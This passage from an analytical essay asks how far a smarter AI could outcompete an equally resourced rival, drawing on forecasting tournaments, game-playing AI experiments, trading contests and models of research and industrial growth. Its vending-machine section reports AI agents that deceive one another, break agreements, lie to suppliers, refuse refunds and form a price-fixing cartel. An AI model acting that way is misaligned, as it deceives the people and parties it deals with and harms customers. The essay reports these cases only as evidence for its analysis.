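| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
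| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |

The heads of large companies earned three times as much as doctors but scored lower. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1% of the population, about three standard deviations above the mean.

The Swedish figures can't support much of this conclusion. The army scored the test from 1 to 9, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, so even a perfect score was only two standard deviations above the mean. Among chief executives, the average score rises with the size of the company, as one would expect if intelligence helped. People also become executives because of ambition or connections, whereas doctors must pass a long series of examinations. Barak and Edelman reply that companies paying such high salaries would hire cleverer executives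 if doing so made them more money. That argument is reasonable within the range of human ability, but it is weak evidence about an AI far outside that range.

A reader of the essay objected that scientists have long-term strategies too. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, and it wasn't obvious that the approach would work until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. Intelligence can pay off in a long project if the people working on it can check each step.

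Barak and Edelman's argument works well for A and B if both have equally good short-term AI. A's only advantage is then in strategy, where they think extra intelligence helps least. But if A is also better at engineering, hacking or research, it could gain a great deal without predicting events years ahead.

### How close people are to the limit

Lawrence made a similar argument earlier. In reply, Sotala agrees that no AI could draw up a single plan covering every contingency, but argues that this doesn't mean people are anywhere near the limit. Human brains have to fit through the birth canal and run on very little energy, and it would be a strange coincidence if intelligence stopped being useful at exactly the level those constraints allow.

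Sotala draws on research into how people become experts. Experts learn to recognise patterns, and in unfamiliar situations they mentally simulate what might happen next. They can learn to do this well only if the same signs reliably precede the same outcomes and they quickly find out when they were wrong. Weather forecasters and chess masters work under these conditions, while stockbrokers and intelligence analysts mostly don't.

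How predictable a subject is also depends on who is predicting it. Weather forecasting relied mostly on guesswork until meteorologists developed a modern theory of the atmosphere. People's mental simulations usually include only about three causes and six steps, perhaps because working memory can't hold more. An AI might simulate thousands of causes, or find useful patterns in data that people consider random.

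His best evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a contest in which volunteers forecast world events. Its most accurate participants became known as superforecasters. On a scale where 0 is perfect and always answering 50% earns 0.5, they averaged 0.25 in the first year, compared with 0.37 for the other participants. By the end of the second year they had reached 0.07. They also outperformed intelligence analysts with access to classified information.

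Superforecasters were at least as accurate 300 days ahead as other forecasters were 100 days ahead. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, cited by Hindustan Times, found that they did as well at 300 days as others did at 60, but on a slightly narrower measure of how well forecasters could tell events that would happen from events that wouldn't.

Chaos can't explain this difference. If errors about politics doubled every month, extending the horizon from 100 to 300 days would take initial knowledge about a hundred times as precise, but superforecasters mostly read the same public news as everyone else. They were better at breaking a question into parts and weighing many possible causes, so other forecasters must have been well short of the limit that chaos sets.

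It is much less clear how much better than superforecasters anyone could be. In an earlier study, Tetlock found that experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of ordinary newspaper readers. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that forecasting politics that far ahead was impossible. They asked what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. It would surely have been very different, but nobody could have said how.

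Sotala points out that forecasters can do better once a surprise has happened. Perhaps nobody could have predicted the attacks of 11 September 2001, but a good forecaster could have estimated afterwards whether the Taliban would hand over Osama bin Laden. If A and B were both surprised, A could still gain by working out the consequences first.

### Correcting course

An AI also doesn't need to see to the end of its plan. A strong chess player can't calculate a win from the first move, but beats a weaker one by responding better to each new position.

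Suppose A is steering a ship that is 1 kilometre off course, and the error doubles every day. After ten days without correction, the ship will be about 1,000 kilometres off course. If A instead takes a new measurement every morning and reduces the error to 1 kilometre, the ship will never be more than 2 kilometres off, so A needs a good forecast for only one day at a time.

Frequent correction works only if A can measure and act often enough. It helps much less with decisions that are hard to reverse, such as building a factory that takes years to finish.

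A can also choose actions that make the future more predictable. It could buy electricity at a fixed price instead of forecasting the market, or stock spare parts. But B can do the same. If B keeps spares for all hundred shipments in the earlier example, A's better forecasts of delays give it no advantage except the money B spends on the spares.

### Have AIs passed the best human forecasters?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. If they are right, the best human forecasters may already be close to the limit of how well such events can be predicted, and A could gain little from trying to forecast them better than B.

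The forecasting platform Metaculus has tested this by comparing ten of its best human forecasters ("Pros") with the ten best AI systems ("bots"). Each team combines its members' forecasts, and the bots can't see the Pros' answers. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the scores for every season so far, with negative scores meaning that the Pros did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score per question | Statistically clear win for the Pros? |
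|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the probability the bots gave the actual outcome to the probability the Pros gave it. The same logarithm determines how fast wealth moves between two people betting against each other. At the Q2 2025 rate, the Pros would have doubled their wealth relative to the bots in about four such questions, but at the summer 2026 rate they would need more than 250.

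The spring comparison used 99 questions, all resolved within about five months. The Pros did better on 64% of them, but the bots tended to win by larger margins. The bots led by 3.47 points on numerical questions and trailed by 2.51 on yes-or-no questions, although these groups are too small to prove much. Nine of the ten Pros individually beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer.

On 5 September 2026 an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, beating hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth. The questions covered about four months and included the price of Brent crude oil and whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres. Hindustan Times notes that the human entrants weren't necessarily the best in the world. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), whose author works with one of the AI forecasting companies, compares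 such results to exhibition matches.

ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI with superforecasters. Half of its questions come from databases of subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts, and the other half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% earns 0.25. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), the superforecasters scored 0.081 in October 2025 and the AI model GPT-4.5 scored 0.101.

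By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute could no longer distinguish the best AIs from superforecasters by accuracy, according to its paper *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. If the leading AI system, made by Cassi AI, were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, luck alone would produce a gap as large as the one observed between them about 41% of the time. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI had done before.

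The superforecasters in this comparison made their predictions in 2024, and the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with AIs answering newer questions. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that these superforecasters worked largely alone, although superforecasters do better in teams, and that they rarely updated their forecasts. The criticism is fair, though Good Judgment sells superforecasts and so has an interest in the result. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

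Good Judgment also suspects that some AIs are copying market prices. Entrants on ForecastBench can see the current price for market questions, and GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) checked the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard as of 11 August. Of those with enough resolved market questions to test, 442 did worse than the price. None reliably beat it, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters. An AI can therefore match superforecasters on these questions while adding little to the information in the market price.

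So far, the evidence doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor. AIs have caught up with trained people but haven't clearly passed them, and none of these contests consists only of geopolitical questions. However, the bots went from far behind the Pros to almost level in about a year. If people are close to the limit of what anyone can predict, the bots' scores should now settle near zero. A large positive score over the next few seasons would show that it is possible to forecast better than the best people.

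### Differences between AIs

For A and B, the gaps between AIs matter more than the gap between AIs and people. In the autumn 2025 Metaculus contest, the five best bots built on GPT-5, which added their own research and checking procedures, beat a simple bot using the same model by 5 to 11 points per question. That lead is about as large as the gain from nine months of progress in the underlying models. A bettor with that lead would double its wealth relative to its rival's in roughly 6 to 14 questions.

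The bots in this comparison used different amounts of compute. In a survey of their makers, prizewinners used a median of about 28 model calls per question and the others about 7. But even the top 15 spent only about $1.40 per question. Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars developing the bot that won the summer 2026 Cup. It beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

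Such a small budget shows that money didn't decide the contest. It also suggests that a competitor could reproduce a good method quickly. The best bots are already hard to separate. In spring 2026, the top two averaged 18.9 and 18.3 points, each with a margin of error of about 4 points or more.

Running more forecasters doesn't help indefinitely either. In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pros, and teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. Larger teams did worse as they included weaker bots. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

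### Harder kinds of forecast

Almost all of these results concern events less than a year away. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the ForecastBench questions resolved by early 2026 were mostly those with the shortest horizons. Skilled AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test them over several years.

A rare test of people's forecasts over a few years suggests that general forecasting skill may be less of an advantage at that range. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate on 38 questions they answered in 2022, which resolved by mid-2025.

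To choose between plans, A also needs to predict what would happen under each one. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AIs on such conditional forecasts about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts it consulted thought AIs had since improved but were still behind the best superforecasters.

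Even an accurate conditional forecast can be misleading. Companies often cut prices because sales are already falling, so a forecaster might correctly expect low sales after a price cut even if sales would have been lower without it. To measure whether AIs can tell causation from correlation, the institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which they can't do with a real economy.

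Forecasters have been especially bad at predicting AI itself. Astral Codex Ten says the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated its progress every year. In summer 2026, these forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. A would need to forecast this kind of progress to know how long its lead over B would last.

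A fast takeoff would make that harder. If ten years of AI progress took four months, a four-month forecast would have to cover as much change in AI as a ten-year forecast does now. But shipments would be no harder to predict than before, as long as ships still took weeks to cross the ocean.

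## What happens in experiments when unequal AIs compete with equal means?

Forecasting tournaments measure how accurate an AI's forecasts are, but not how much it could win by acting on them against a rival. Board games measure this more directly, because researchers can give two programs the same hardware, or give one of them less, and count the wins. Since 2025, AI companies have also run small markets in which several AI agents compete to make money.

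### Go on a twelfth of the hardware

AlphaGo Lee, the version of DeepMind's Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned partly from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing itself. It uses a neural network to estimate which moves are promising and who is likely to win, then searches ahead for a better move. Training teaches the network to predict the search's choice and the game's winner, which improves the next search.

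*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reported a match between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Lee. AlphaGo Zero, which had trained for three days, won all 100 games while playing on four of Google's AI chips (TPUs), compared with AlphaGo Lee's 48.

Another match in the same paper is probably the closest real counterpart to A and B. AlphaGo Master had the same network design and search method as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and kept some hand-coded features. In the match, both programs ran on a single machine with four TPUs, though they had not necessarily had equal training. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11.

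Researchers usually measure strength in such games with Elo ratings. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, its expected score per game, counting a draw as half, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 200 points is therefore worth about 76% of the points, and a lead of 400 about 91%.

To find out why AlphaGo Zero was so strong, Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same games and gave each the same thinking time. A newer type of network added more than 600 Elo points. Using one network instead of two to predict both the next move and the winner added about another 600. A 600-point lead wins about 97% of games, so either design choice alone could give a program that advantage over a rival with the same data and thinking time.

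Predicting what experts would do was less useful. The researchers trained a network of the same design on human games, and it predicted professional players' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's did. But AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train. If A only learned to predict what good managers would decide, it might likewise manage about as well as they do.

### When the chips are different

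In 2018 AlphaZero, which plays chess, shogi and Go, played Stockfish, a champion chess program that relied on knowledge its programmers had built in. AlphaZero won 155 games, drew 839 and lost 6, according to Silver, Hubert and colleagues in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. It examined 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million, but chose them far more selectively. AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, when it examined about one position for every 10,000 that Stockfish did.

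These figures understate how much computation AlphaZero needed, because evaluating a position with a large neural network takes much more calculation than Stockfish's method did. Both programs used 44 ordinary processor cores, but AlphaZero also had four TPUs. Stockfish couldn't have used TPUs, so there was no obvious way to give the two programs equal hardware.

The comparison is cleaner in Go, where AlphaZero played a version of AlphaGo Zero that had the same hardware and had trained for the same number of steps. AlphaZero won 61% of the games, so these two similar designs were much closer in strength than AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Lee had been.

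Training also took far more compute than playing. AlphaZero used 5,000 TPUs for nine hours to generate its practice games for chess. The four TPUs it played on would have needed about 15 months to do the same work. If A and B have equal compute overall, a system that plays efficiently because it used a lot of compute in training isn't necessarily making better use of its chips.

### The value of extra compute

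Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how training compute affects strength at Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces and the first to connect their two sides of the board wins. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks of different sizes, saved 2,800 versions of them at various stages of training, and had them play hundreds of millions of games.

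A program with twice its opponent's training compute won about two thirds of the time. Jones points out that a simple lottery would give the same result. Suppose each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. Then

chance that A wins = A's compute / (A's compute + B's compute)

With ten times B's compute, A would win about 91% of games. If tripling software efficiency had the same effect as tripling compute, an A with software three times as efficient as B's would win 75% of games and about 97% of 11-game matches.

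Jones also found that training could replace computation during play. On the largest board, a program with ten times the training compute needed only about a fifteenth of the playing compute to reach the same strength, until it was hardly searching at all. Suppose B uses 100 units of compute for training and 1,500 for playing. A could match B by using 1,000 for training and only 100 for playing, a total of 1,100 units instead of 1,600. But if B needed only 150 units for all its games, the extra training would take more compute than it saved. A can therefore gain on a rival with equal compute by dividing its compute better between training and use.

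Strength in Hex rose smoothly with compute. This fits Christiano's expectation of gradual progress, although Jones warns that the smoothness could be specific to a game with such simple rules. The experiments were also small. The largest board was 9 by 9, and training a program to near-perfect play on it took about three hours on one gaming graphics card. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites later work by Neumann and Gros that found similar patterns in two other simple games, Connect Four and Pentago.

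Extra compute stops helping once a program plays perfectly. On a small Hex board, two programs with equal compute might both reach that point, and better software would then give no advantage. Making the board one cell wider multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by about seven, so on a larger board a better program can keep its advantage for longer as compute grows.

Something similar may be happening in chess, where experts believe perfect play leads to a draw. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports that Stockfish won the 2026 Top Chess Engine Championship final by only 59 points to 41. Stockfish took between 52 and 59 points in each of its last seven finals, according to the scores in *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (Blass, 2026). A small advantage can therefore produce the same winner year after year. How much that advantage is worth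 depends on how the prize is divided. A company with Stockfish's advantage might win every contract that goes to the best bidder, but only slightly more than half of a market split between two similar products.

### How much material skill is worth

Strong chess players have long handicapped themselves against weaker opponents by removing one of their own pieces. Volunteers have adapted Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's ideas, to play this way against people. The largest handicap at which the program still scores half the points shows how much material its extra skill is worth against a given opponent and speed of play.

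The table draws on three accounts by the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who helps run the project, including *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) and *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*. It also draws on two of the project's own reports, Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

| What Leela gave up | Time limit for the human | Opponent | Points, Leela first |
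|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Blitz (a few minutes) | Hikaru Nakamura, then world number two | 14–2 |
| Rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Nakamura | 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | 44.5–14.5 |
| Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Players with an average rating of 2166 | 22–9 |
| Queen, in return for a knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Jeffery Xiong, an elite grandmaster | 14–20 |
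| Queen | 5 minutes, plus 3 seconds a move | Levy Rozman, an international master | 2–3 |

In fast games, even the best human players lost to the AI despite a rook's advantage. Several grandmasters tried the queen-for-knight challenge, but only Xiong came out ahead. Nakamura drew a match against the version without a queen, in games even faster than blitz.

Slow games are much harder for Leela. The Jerusalem report estimates that an international master rated about 2400 would score half the points against Leela with an extra rook, which it values at about four pawns, and that a strong grandmaster rated about 2600 would do so with an extra knight, which it values at about three. At this level, one more pawn's worth of material makes up for about 200 rating points. This exchange rate is rough, because the event included only 31 games with a missing rook and two with a missing knight.

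Thinking time greatly changes the exchange rate. In a 60-move game, the slow time limit gives a player about two hours instead of five minutes. Leela, which always played at blitz speed, performed about 600 rating points worse when its human opponents had this extra time. A fast takeoff could give A a similar advantage over B's owners if they had to respond to A's moves in hours instead of months.

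The handicaps are smaller than they sound. By the traditional values (1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen), each side starts with 39 points of material, not counting the king. Without a rook, Leela has 34, so its opponent has about 15% more. Without a queen, it has 30, and its opponent has 30% more. Either handicap would normally decide a game between equally strong masters, so these results show that skill can overcome a normally decisive shortage, though not that it can overcome an opponent with several times as much material.

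### Playing for mistakes

Against a perfect opponent, Leela would lose if it started without a rook, however well it played. Its extra skill can make up for missing material only because people make mistakes, and it has learned to play in ways that encourage them. It also avoids exchanging pieces. Kaufman explains that one-for-one exchanges make the shortage proportionally larger, and that being behind by 5 to 4 is worse than being behind by 9 to 8. Sadler, a grandmaster and chess writer, says that keeping up the tension matters much more in these games than playing the best moves, even if it means sacrificing more pawns.

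At first the developers set Leela to assume that its opponent was weaker. *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* reports that later versions trained for particular handicaps were much stronger. A reader commenting on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, who was unsure of the details, says that Leela trained against programs that imitate human players. An earlier version apparently played worse if it searched too far ahead, because the search found how a perfect opponent could answer its best tricks.

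People who beat Leela had to play very accurately. In the Jerusalem event, the five players who won with an extra rook all scored at least 97% for accuracy when Stockfish checked their moves, and some players lost with scores above 90%. If B made fewer mistakes than a human master, A's skill would be worth less material. Kaufman thinks Leela's approach also works against other chess programs, but its advantage over a normal engine is probably smaller against a traditional program than against one that imitates human play.

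The online results probably overstate Leela's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning stop playing or choose a smaller head start, while people who keep losing carry on. The Jerusalem players competed for prize money and couldn't use computer help, so their results are more reliable. Most of them were young and probably better than their ratings, in which case their results slightly understate Leela's strength.

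### Six traders with $10,000 each

In October 2025 a company called Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrencies. The models received the same instructions and market data. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the contest, Alpha Arena, as a test of whether a model could trade systematically with little guidance and no human intervention.

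After about two weeks, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max was first with $12,231 and DeepSeek second with $10,489, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. The other four had lost between 42% and 59% of their money, and GPT-5 was last with $4,126. The six models' combined money fell from $60,000 to about $42,300.

The models started with equal money and soon had unequal balances, but much of the gap could be luck. ForkLog's *DeepSeek Surpasses GPT-5 in Cryptocurrency Trading Competition* reports that nine days into the contest, DeepSeek had $22,031 and Qwen had $18,014. DeepSeek then lost more than half its balance in the final week. A threefold gap between first and last place is weak evidence of skill if one trader's balance can double and then halve in two weeks. Such large swings also suggest that the models were betting too much, and Kelly showed that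 this can ruin even a good forecaster.

A single season can't establish which model was the best trader. Suppose A is better than B and has a 60% chance of finishing ahead in any one season. B would still win a best-of-five series 32% of the time. A would need about 65 independent seasons to have a 95% chance of winning more of them than B.

### Vending machines and broken promises

Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, has language models run simulated vending machine businesses. In Vending-Bench 2, the single-player version, each model starts with $500 and runs its business for a simulated year. In the multiplayer version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another, so they can compete on price or make deals.

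In the summer of 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines on a busy San Francisco street. Each paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's report that Sol persuaded the others not to sell for less than $2.15, then immediately cut its own price to $2.14. If customers bought 30 bottles a day and always chose the cheapest machine, three machines charging $2.15 would each make $6.50 a day. Sol would make $19.20 a day by undercutting the others, until they cut their prices too.

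Sol's trick didn't win the contest. Opus 5 finished first with an average balance of $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). In April, however, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had beaten Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-5.5 had won with honest tactics, while Opus had lied to suppliers and refused refunds. Altman has an interest in this account, but Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs*, an automated summary of the testing company's posts, also says that misconduct didn't improve results.

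These rounds involved different models, so we can't tell from them whether one agent would keep winning. They suggest that bargaining and collusion matter a lot when a few AIs share a small market. Futurism reports that Claude formed a price-fixing cartel in an Arena contest in February 2026. A cartel can raise every member's profits without giving any of them an advantage over the others. To gain on B, A would have to get a larger share of those profits or be better at judging when B was about to break the deal.

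Ordinary competence may matter more than either. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000 in the single-player version, and Gemini 3 Pro just under $5,500. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 a year. Opus 4.6 made only about 13% of that amount. A could multiply its income several times just by choosing better suppliers, prices and stock.

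### From games to business

In Go, chess and Hex, both players see the whole board and take turns. B can't protect itself by flipping a coin, as it could in matching pennies, because A sees each move before replying. Companies hide their plans and often have to act at the same time, so B would have defences that a chess player lacks.

An AI can also practice a game quickly because the rules let it simulate the game exactly. AlphaGo Zero was given the rules of Go and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. An AI can't launch a product millions of times to see what customers do. It could use a simulation, but would have to discover which parts of the simulation were wrong. Skill in business or politics may therefore take much longer to acquire, even for an AI that learns games quickly.

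A losing chess player can't get extra pieces or have someone stop the game because the winner is becoming too powerful, whereas B could raise money, hire advisers or ask a court to intervene. The market trials also leave most of this out. No competition authority investigates the simulated vending machines, and traders with $10,000 each are too small to provoke much reaction from the rest of the market, while an AI trading billions would soon attract regulators' attention.

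In one respect, though, games understate what a more capable AI could gain. In chess, Stockfish can win seven finals in a row and still start the eighth with the same pieces as its opponent, whereas a company that wins a contract can spend the profits on more chips before it bids for the next one.

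## How quickly can better thinking produce more physical resources?

An AI that thinks better than its rivals can turn that advantage into physical resources through experiments, construction, trade or other people's help, and each takes a different amount of time. A software test might take a minute, a loan a few weeks and a power station several years. A company can spend its profits on chips only if somebody has made them, and a design for a better chip is worth little until somebody has tested and built it.

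### Choosing what to test

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models research as a search through a pool of ideas, most of them useless. An agent tests one idea at a time. With probability β it picks the most useful idea available, and otherwise it picks at random from a pool in which a share r of the ideas is useful. Its chance of testing a useful idea is therefore β + (1 − β)r. If β₁ is A's value and β₂ is B's, A's speed relative to B's is

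speed-up = [β₁ + (1 − β₁)r] / [β₂ + (1 − β₂)r]

Suppose β is 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. If half the ideas in the pool are useful, A is only about 1.7 times as fast, because B often succeeds by luck. If one idea in twenty is useful, A is about 6.2 times as fast. As useful ideas become rarer, the speed-up approaches an upper limit of β₁/β₂, which is 9 here.

This ceiling depends heavily on how good B already is. Since β can't be more than 1, A can never be more than twice as fast as a rival that chooses well half the time, however intelligent A becomes. In a gradual takeoff, B is likely to be nearly as good as A, so the ceiling could be very low. If B's β were 0.8, even a perfect chooser would be at most 1.25 times as fast as B.

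Luuk checked the formula with simulations in which some ideas become testable only after the agent has confirmed others. A test takes 1 unit of time in the digital setting and 100 in the physical one. Some versions add ten "gates", ideas that the agent can test only after a long wait for authorisation. The table shows the average time, across 100 runs, that each agent took to find every improvement it could reach.

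| Setting | B (β = 0.1) | A (β = 0.9) | Perfect chooser (β = 1) | A's speed-up over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge already available, few useless ideas | 22.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 1.8 |
| Most knowledge already available, many useless ideas | 97.8 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 7.5 |
| Digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| Digital, with gates | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 |
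| Physical, with gates | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 |

Luuk emphasises that even a perfect chooser needs 902 units in the physical setting, compared with 9.4 in the digital one. He concludes that intelligence can't make physical discovery fast, and that being much faster than a rival doesn't necessarily mean making rapid progress.

In a contest between A and B, though, slow experiments may increase the value of choosing well. The 902 units amount to only about nine physical tests in a row. If each test took a week, A would finish in about ten weeks and B in about 88, so A would have a year and a half to exploit its discoveries before B caught up. If each test took a minute, A's lead would be only about 80 minutes.

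The gates have a similar effect. Luuk finds that they slow intelligent agents disproportionately, because these agents waste little time elsewhere. In the digital setting, the gates cut A's speed-up from 8.6 to 2.8 but lengthen its lead from about 80 time units to 95. Delays that apply to everyone give people longer to notice and stop A, but in this simulation they don't help B catch up.

### Faster, cheaper or fewer experiments

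The gap between the physical and digital settings comes almost entirely from Luuk's assumption that each physical test takes 100 times as long as a digital one. With that assumption, the whole search took about 96 times as long. He acknowledges that the model's strongest assumption is that a test takes the same amount of time however intelligent the agent is.

A more capable AI might invent a better instrument or find a quick measurement that can replace a slow one. Luuk correctly replies that somebody would have to test the new method too, but A would need to do so only once. Suppose A has ten week-long tests ahead of it. If it first spends three weeks developing an instrument that reduces each test to a day, it will finish in about four and a half weeks instead of ten.

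The agents in the model also test one idea at a time. In reality, B could make up for poor judgement by testing nine ideas at once, and would usually find a useful one. It would then keep up with A fairly well but pay for about nine times as many experiments, so A's advantage would be lower spending rather than speed. Luuk points out that running tests in parallel doesn't make any single test shorter, and that some tests have to wait for the results of others. This limits A more than B, since A already wastes few tests.

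Simulation can replace some experiments. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to accelerate research most in fields that can advance through reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computational biology. They expect smaller gains in particle physics and drug development, which depend on slow or expensive experiments. Luuk, who works in drug research, says that making a molecule usually takes days or weeks, testing it for toxicity takes weeks or months, and clinical trials take years. A developer who could predict perfectly which drug will work would still have to run the trials.

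Luuk doesn't count a prediction as knowledge until an experiment has confirmed it. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, for example, but didn't detect it until 2012. That standard is reasonable for science but too strict for business. As with the late shipments, A can act on a prediction that is 80% likely to be right while B waits for proof.

### What an AI is allowed to do

An AI with a confirmed discovery may still lack the access or authority to use it. Luuk represents an agent's real-world competence as

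competence = IKC + KC + C

where I is intelligence, K is relevant knowledge and C is control, meaning the actions the agent can carry out with its tools, access and permissions. All three run from 0 to 1. The first term is what the agent achieves by discovering things, the second is what it achieves by following known procedures, and the third is the effect of having control even without understanding. A foolish dictator, for example, can do enormous damage.

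The formula's structure gives control far more weight than intelligence. It can be written as C × [1 + K(1 + I)], so doubling control always doubles competence. Raising intelligence from zero to the maximum increases competence by at most half, and only if the agent already has all the relevant knowledge. Luuk describes the formula as a way to keep the different routes to impact separate, not as a calibrated law. It therefore can't show that control matters more than intelligence, but it is a useful reminder that A needs both.

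Institutions can be slow to grant control. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason is a rule requiring at least 15 days' public notice for such meetings. Better forecasting might have led A to book the meeting earlier, but it wouldn't have shortened the notice period.

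### Robots that build robots

In a 2025 piece for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar argued that AI could cause an "industrial explosion". AI would first make human workers more productive by directing them, and then robots would build more robots. Human workers are the hardest factory input to increase, so production could grow much faster once machines could replace them.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026), a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), estimates how quickly a fully automated economy could reproduce its own equipment if it reinvested everything it made. He calculates this from the American government's tables of what each industry buys from every other. For example, steel mills need ore and electricity, machine makers need steel, and power stations need machines.

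With factories running almost around the clock, the stock of equipment would grow at a rate of about 0.79 a year. Each $100 of equipment would add new equipment at a rate of about $79 a year, after replacing whatever wore out. Because the new equipment would immediately start producing more, the total would double in about ten and a half months.

Replacing human workers is a small part of the cost. Binder assumes a mass-produced robot would cost $30,000 and could work 8,760 hours a year in place of people earning $30 an hour. It would do about $260,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks. According to *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, Binder's more detailed account, the economy would still double in just over two years if robots and computing cost ten times as much and factories kept their current hours.

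His other estimates vary with the assumptions, and some come from later parts of the same series, *The AI industrial explosion part 2* and *The AI industrial explosion part 3*.

| Assumptions | Time to double |
|---|---|
| Full automation, factories running almost around the clock | about 10½ months |
| Full automation, factories keeping their current hours | about 15 months |
| Full automation, with only half of output reinvested | 20 months |
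| Full automation, with no fossil fuels | closer to two years than one |
| Full automation, with production methods redesigned for robots | 4–8 months |
| Electricity production, starting from today's economy | about four years, then two more to double again |

Most of these figures are for an economy that has already shifted to making machines. Today's economy makes plenty of consumer goods and services but too few machine tools and metals for rapid growth. Electricity production is especially slow to expand because the industry is already large and power stations need a lot of equipment. *The AI industrial explosion part 4* identifies energy production as the tightest bottleneck with current technology.

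### The cost of starting small

The second part of Binder's series also includes a simpler model in which investors use some of the economy's output to build a fully automated sector, which then reinvests everything it makes. Let g be the automated sector's growth rate, s the share of national output that investors put into it each year, and v the equipment needed per dollar of annual output. The time until total output has doubled is then

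(1/g) × ln(1 + gv/s)

Because s appears inside a logarithm, large changes in investment have a fairly small effect on how long output takes to double. If investors put in 13% of national output, roughly what the United States now spends on structures, equipment and housing, total output doubles in about five years. If they invest 0.1%, or 130 times less, doubling takes about twelve years.

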